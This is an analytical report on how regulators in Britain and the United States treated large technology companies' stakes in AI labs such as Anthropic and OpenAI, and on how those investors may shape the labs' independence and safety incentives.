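| Microsoft–Inflection | September 2024 | A merger, but no competition concern |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | Not a merger: British sales and market share too small |
| Google–Anthropic | November 2024 | Not a merger: no material influence |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | No new merger: influence since 2019, but no later move to control |

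The Mistral decision is the closest comparison for Salesforce, because Microsoft's investment was small. The CMA found that Microsoft's other agreements with Mistral did not make the lab dependent on Microsoft, according to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*. A merger doesn't require buying shares. Microsoft hired the core team of the startup Inflection and gained access to its intellectual property, which the CMA treated as acquiring a business. The CMA cleared that deal because Inflection had little presence in Britain.

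Google had a stronger position in Anthropic than Microsoft had in Mistral, but the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) also found no material influence. Google held non-voting shares and notes convertible only into non-voting shares. It had no right to a board seat, and its computing and distribution agreements were not exclusive. It did have a right to consult Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA accepted that such a right could in principle help an investor influence a company, but noted that other investors had the same or similar rights.

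That right was in a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of it only in April 2024, while examining Amazon's investment. Regulators can easily miss this kind of influence because a shareholder register doesn't show it.

The CMA closed the Amazon case in September 2024, as Data Phoenix's *The UK's CMA closed its investigation on the Alphabet Google Anthropic partnership* notes. It did not have to decide whether Amazon had influence, because Anthropic was still too small in Britain. A new case would probably not end that way, because the sales threshold is now £100 million, about 0.2% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

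Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI came closest to qualifying for merger review. The CMA opened its inquiry in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and reinstated him within days. Microsoft may have played an important part in his return. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and still had "a high level" of it, but had not gained control. One reason was that OpenAI had begun to rely less on Microsoft for computing.

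By then the CMA could no longer review the influence that Microsoft had acquired in 2019. It had not reviewed the original investment because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain, and British law generally allows only four months for a review once a deal is complete and public. An early investor can therefore avoid review because the lab is too small at the time of the deal and the deadline has passed by the time the lab has grown.

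The CMA stressed that it had not found the partnership free of competition concerns. Critics suspected political pressure to put economic growth first. Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove called the outcome a sign that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. Microsoft replied that the partnership promoted competition and innovation. The decision rests on a plausible reading of the law, but the law itself is the greater weakness because it gave the CMA no later chance to examine the 2019 deal.

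### Minority stakes in American law

American law sets no deadline for the government to challenge an investment. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers the purchase of any part of another company's stock if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. The best-known case involved du Pont, a chemical company that bought about 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919 and sold it paint and fabrics. The government sued in 1949, and in 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against du Pont because its shares had helped it win General Motors' business. A cloud provider that invests in a lab and then sells it computing power is in a similar position, although du Pont's shares carried votes and the cloud provider's may not.

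The Clayton Act exempts shares bought solely for investment, as long as the owner doesn't use them to reduce competition. US antitrust agencies have rarely challenged passive stakes in rivals, but their 2023 merger guidelines say that a minority stake can harm competition through influence over the rival, weaker incentives to compete or access to confidential information.

A separate law, the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act, requires companies to report large purchases in advance. It applies mainly to voting shares, above a threshold of $133.9 million in 2026, and treats the common forms of AI investment as follows:

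- **Non-voting shares:** the buyer does not have to report them, whatever their value. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are of this type.
- **Convertible notes:** the buyer does not report them when it buys them. It may have to report before it converts them into voting shares, but not if they convert into non-voting ones.
- **Passive investments:** a buyer can hold up to 10% of the voting shares without reporting if it has no intention of influencing the company's basic decisions. The agencies have long regarded a competitor's purchase as inconsistent with that exemption, so Salesforce could not safely rely on it for voting shares in Anthropic.

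These exemptions remove only the duty to report, so the government can still challenge an unreported stake under section 7. But it must first find out about the stake, and then prove harm without votes or board seats as evidence.

The Clayton Act also limits when a person can serve as a director of two competing companies. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until March 2023. Microsoft later gained a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board but gave it up in July 2024 as regulators took an interest.

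### The proposal to make Google sell

The most direct American attempt to separate an investor from an AI lab came in an internet search case. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. That November, the Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search, which would have included its stake in Anthropic.

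Anthropic objected that losing Google's backing would help OpenAI and Microsoft. In March 2025, the Justice Department dropped its proposal to make Google sell its AI stakes, citing the risk of unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry, and asked instead for advance notice of future AI investments. Judge Amit Mehta's decision that September let Google keep both Chrome and its AI stakes.

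No American case against any of the AI stakes appears to have followed by December 2026. The FTC did open a broader antitrust investigation of Microsoft in late 2024, which covers its cloud, software and AI businesses, according to press reports. In November 2026, the week of Anthropic's listing, Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it began the 6(b) study, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, Lichtenberg reports.

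On October 26, 2026, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives in a consumer protection investigation of AI safety, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). That investigation is separate from the study of cloud partnerships.

### New rivals or stronger incumbents

There is good evidence that the stakes have financed competition. Google has backed Anthropic, which has used outside capital to become a serious rival to both Google and OpenAI. In 2023, few other investors could have offered a lab both billions of dollars and the computing it needed. Lichtenberg compares the Anthropic stakes with Microsoft's 1997 purchase of non-voting shares in Apple. That money helped a struggling rival survive, and Apple later became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

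The case that the deals entrench large companies is stronger in cloud computing than in AI models. A new lab without a large backer has to compete for chips against labs whose suppliers are also their shareholders. Established cloud providers gain a guaranteed customer, fees on its sales and an early view of what the next models will require. A smaller cloud company can offer a lab cheaper computing, but it can't match a $10 billion investment.

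Some of the risk falls outside antitrust law, because a deal can expose many companies to the same losses without reducing competition among them. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) discusses how an AI downturn could hurt workers and retirement savers, including people who own no AI shares.

Forcing investors to sell their shares would address only a small part of the competition problem. If Google sold its stake tomorrow, Anthropic would still owe Google for years of computing, and Google would still collect fees on Claude and see how its cloud customers use Claude. Regulators would address those conflicts more directly by limiting how a provider may use a rival's data and barring it from favoring its own partners when chips are scarce. These rules would also let labs keep raising money from the few companies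 able to supply it on this scale.

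## What the stakes mean for labs' independence and safety incentives

An investor can influence a lab by voting its shares, by attaching conditions to its money, or by supplying something the lab can't easily replace. Amazon and Google have little voting power over Anthropic but a good deal of influence through the other two means, while Salesforce has very little influence of any kind.

### Votes at Anthropic

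All of Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are Class N stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this class as "primarily strategic business partners". The table lists all five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders, among others | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders |
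| N | Business partners; Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders win it whenever most of them agree. If they can't agree, the votes from their share are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it.

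Zinner reports that the trust elects the other four directors, although one of those choices needs further approval. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and appoint their own successors by majority vote. Amazon and Google therefore have no vote on any director and no say in choosing the trustees who elect the majority of them.

It is unclear whether Salesforce holds Class A or Class N shares. Its business ties to Anthropic would fit Class N, but it also invested in ordinary funding rounds alongside venture capital funds. The class hardly matters, because even Class A stock would give Salesforce little voting power. At the listing price it owned about 94 million shares, which as Class A stock would carry roughly half a percent of the general vote, or about 1% if the founders were deadlocked.

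*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that contracts also cap how much of Anthropic its two largest investors can own, at 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google. Amazon's cap prevents it from converting all its notes into shares, and the rest remain an interest-free loan. Amazon's reported 14.6% stake exceeds this cap, probably because the cap is based on a broader count of shares. If that count includes shares Anthropic has promised but not issued, Amazon owns about 10.7%.

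Each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps offer Anthropic little protection. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon chose not to waive its cap for the listing. Amazon may prefer a smaller formal stake, which attracts less attention from regulators.

### Conditions on the money

In March 2026 Google agreed to invest up to $30 billion in Anthropic. It bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares and promised up to $20 billion more, available until December 2030, if Anthropic met certain conditions. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, puts the amount Google can tie to revenue targets at $30 billion, apparently including the part it had already paid.

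The conditions concern Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months and its computing agreements with other companies. Google can defer the money that depends on revenue. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets so far, but it blacked them out in the public copies of the contracts.

Targets like these reward growth. A lab that holds back a model for more safety testing earns less in the meantime and might miss a target. A short delay would do limited damage, since each target covers twelve months. Amazon's promise of up to $15 billion more also rewards size, because Anthropic gets the money in steps of $5 billion as it reaches milestones for computing capacity. Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, but only to rent chips. Neither Zinner nor Rijo describes any payment that depends on safety work.

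These incentives are weaker than they were in March because Anthropic needs the money less. Google's $10 billion purchase at the listing counted toward the investment it had promised and left another $10 billion available. That remaining $10 billion is about 4% of the roughly $250 billion in cash Anthropic had after the listing, and a company with that much cash can withstand missing a revenue target.

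### Dependence on competitors

In its final prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that this creates conflicts that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It warns that these companies see its prices, may put their own computing needs first, and may learn things about its operations that help them build competing products.

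A prospectus lists nearly everything that could go wrong, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so a warning in one is weak evidence that a partner has behaved badly. Zinner similarly argues that the existence of suppliers' contract rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic.

The contracts give Anthropic little room to threaten to leave its three cloud providers. It can end an agreement only if the provider seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, though it can also cancel Microsoft capacity that is never delivered.

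Anthropic buys computing from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's space and AI company, which makes the rival Grok models. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised computing is available, and from early 2027 either side can cancel the agreements with 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI could then take away a large part of Anthropic's computing within three months, whether or not it owned any Anthropic shares.

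### Altman's return to OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no board seat and no formal way to intervene, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

Within three days, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them and wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. On November 21, OpenAI announced a deal to bring Altman back. Three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

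Those events are well documented, but how far Microsoft caused the outcome is a matter of inference. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and his dismissal endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Still, Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave believable. That week Benioff also offered to match the pay of OpenAI researchers who joined Salesforce, but Salesforce had nothing close to Microsoft's computing power or its access to OpenAI's technology.

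This was not a clear case of an investor overruling a safety decision. A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused it, but Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

The directors chosen by Anthropic's trust have a majority on the board, but they could face the same difficulty. If they dismissed Dario Amodei, the chief executive, any of the large cloud providers could offer him and his staff jobs and computing power.

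### Jassy's call to the White House

In June 2026, an Anthropic investor without a vote played some part in the government's decision to restrict the lab's newest products. Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 on June 9. On June 12, the Trump administration ordered it to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models worldwide. It said the government believed there was a way around a safeguard meant to keep Fable from helping with cyberattacks.

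The events before the order are known mainly from unnamed sources. According to Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon researchers found the weakness while testing Fable, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials during a call arranged to discuss something else. They encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy reportedly told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other labs'.

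The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) cites a source who said Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week. That makes his call look less decisive than in Nolan's account, where it sets off the whole chain of events. The government was also already on bad terms with Anthropic. Jassy's call probably affected the timing, but there is no way to know whether the order would have come without it.

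His motive is even less certain. The people who described the call as unplanned were familiar with Amazon and had some reason to present it that way. But Amazon sells Claude to its own customers and owned a large part of Anthropic, then valued at $965 billion. A 10% fall in that value would have cost Amazon about $10 billion, a large loss to accept in order to help its own Nova models. A real worry about security is at least as plausible as an attempt to hurt a competitor.

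Fable was back on the market by the autumn, after the restriction ended. That autumn, Mowshowitz listed Fable's data-retention rules among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter.

Amazon's influence here came from its ability to test the model and from Jassy's access to senior officials, neither of which was limited by its shares being non-voting. If the reports are accurate, Amazon also looked for flaws and reported them, as safety advocates generally want powerful outsiders to do, although the government's response may have been out of proportion.

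### The Pentagon dispute

Investors pressed Anthropic during its dispute with the US military in early 2026, mostly to ease tensions. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on banning its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then moved to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which could have forced military contractors to stop using its models.

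Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), which cites seven people who knew about the discussions, reports that investors told Anthropic's executives they still supported the company but wanted a settlement. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted executives and discussed possible solutions with other investors, and some investors approached people they knew in the administration. Several were annoyed with Amodei for antagonizing officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

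Some of the same investors accepted that Amodei couldn't simply give in, because he would lose employees and customers who admired his position. Financial incentives don't always conflict with principle. The contract was worth only about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the time, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store.

For *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, Mathews (2026) interviewed six Anthropic investors and found them divided. One said flatly that he disagreed with the company's position. Another thought Anthropic had done the right thing even if it lost money. None of the six ran a large strategic investor, and they had little power to change Anthropic's policy.

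Amazon's Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the lab came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to two people cited in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). A trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia did write to the Pentagon to express concern, but it avoided naming Anthropic in the letter. Investors' silence is hard to interpret, though, because one investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked for it.

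In these accounts, no investor threatened to withhold money unless Anthropic dropped its restrictions. Anthropic kept them despite considerable pressure, and by June its relations with parts of the government showed signs of improving. But caution was popular in this case, and the lost contract was small. A safety measure that cut Anthropic's revenue by a tenth and won no public support would be a harder test.

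### Whether investors make caution pay

The hopeful view is that business customers want safe models, so investors who want revenue will want safety too. Salesforce Ventures makes this case about Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to judge and correct its own answers against a set of written principles. The firm tried the approach out with technology chiefs at large companies and with Salesforce's product teams, and came to see it as "a key selling point". It expected companies to value control over the principles their models follow.

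This argument has some merit, even though an investor wrote it while celebrating a successful bet. A bank will pay for a model that follows instructions and doesn't invent account balances. It has much less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people. If a model helps a stranger attack a hospital, the hospital suffers most of the harm, and the bank may never hear of it. So customers give labs more financial reason to work on reliability and control than on the largest risks.

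Rising valuations, however, weaken the incentive to be cautious. If Anthropic kept its listing valuation of about 22 times revenue, caution that cost $1 billion a year in sales would reduce the company's value by about $22 billion. Shareholders couldn't remove the founders over that loss, but many employees own stock, and a falling share price makes it harder to recruit and raise money. The computing contracts add to the pressure because they require minimum payments even while Anthropic holds a model back.

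Having several rival backers gives Anthropic some protection against pressure from any one of them. If Google made an unwelcome demand, Anthropic could look to Amazon or Microsoft for money and computing power, an option OpenAI largely lacked in 2023. The protection is weaker when all the backers want the same thing, because Anthropic can't turn to one to avoid another's demand. All three cloud providers earn more when Anthropic trains larger models and sells more of the models' output, and all three want good relations with the US government.

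An investor in many labs might also prefer that they race less. Suppose two labs rush out models to take customers from each other. An investor with equal stakes in both gains nothing when customers switch between them, but shares the losses if the rush leads to a disaster that turns the public against AI. Antitrust authorities worry about this kind of softened competition, but here it could do some good. This is reasoning about incentives, without evidence that any of these investors has acted on them.

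Salesforce's incentives on Anthropic's prices almost cancel out. Its 0.5% stake corresponds to about $340 million of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, and its token bill is about $300 million. If competition cut all of Anthropic's prices by 10%, and sales volumes and costs stayed the same, Salesforce would save $30 million as a customer and lose about $34 million as an owner, before tax. Better models would matter far more than either sum, because they could improve Salesforce's products or replace some of them.

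Nvidia and the cloud providers have a clearer interest in labs racing, even when they own stakes in several of them. A lab that fears falling behind buys more chips and computing power, and these suppliers make money whichever lab wins. The investors with enough influence to slow the race are therefore also the labs' largest suppliers. An investor that helped competing labs agree to slow down could also face an antitrust case, whatever its motive.

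### Mowshowitz on the prospectus and the trust

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic made itself sound too much like a normal company in its prospectus. He complains that the prospectus mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and treats alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, mostly as an ordinary engineering matter. He thinks Anthropic downplays both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

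Companies have a legal reason to warn investors about anything that might reduce profits. If Anthropic expected to give up large sums for safety, it should have said so emphatically, so the restrained language Mowshowitz describes is some evidence that it doesn't expect to. The restraint could also just reflect its lawyers' caution.

His point about racing is more serious. By his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it won't slow development of the most capable models unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic would face this competitive pressure even if Amazon, Google and Salesforce sold all their shares.

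Mowshowitz also doesn't expect much from the trust. He argues that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The membership gives his view some support, since none of the four trustees in place at the filing made a career in AI safety. They were the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

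Anthropic sees the trust's purpose differently. As a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a social purpose written into its charter, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. It says it created the trust to help it strike that balance, and that the trustees are meant to bring expertise in national security, public policy and social enterprise as well as AI safety. People with that background may be well suited to judging whether executives are being honest or reckless, but they would need good technical advice to tell whether a particular model is safe to release. They would also have to act against founders who control most of the general vote and whose staff could leave with them.
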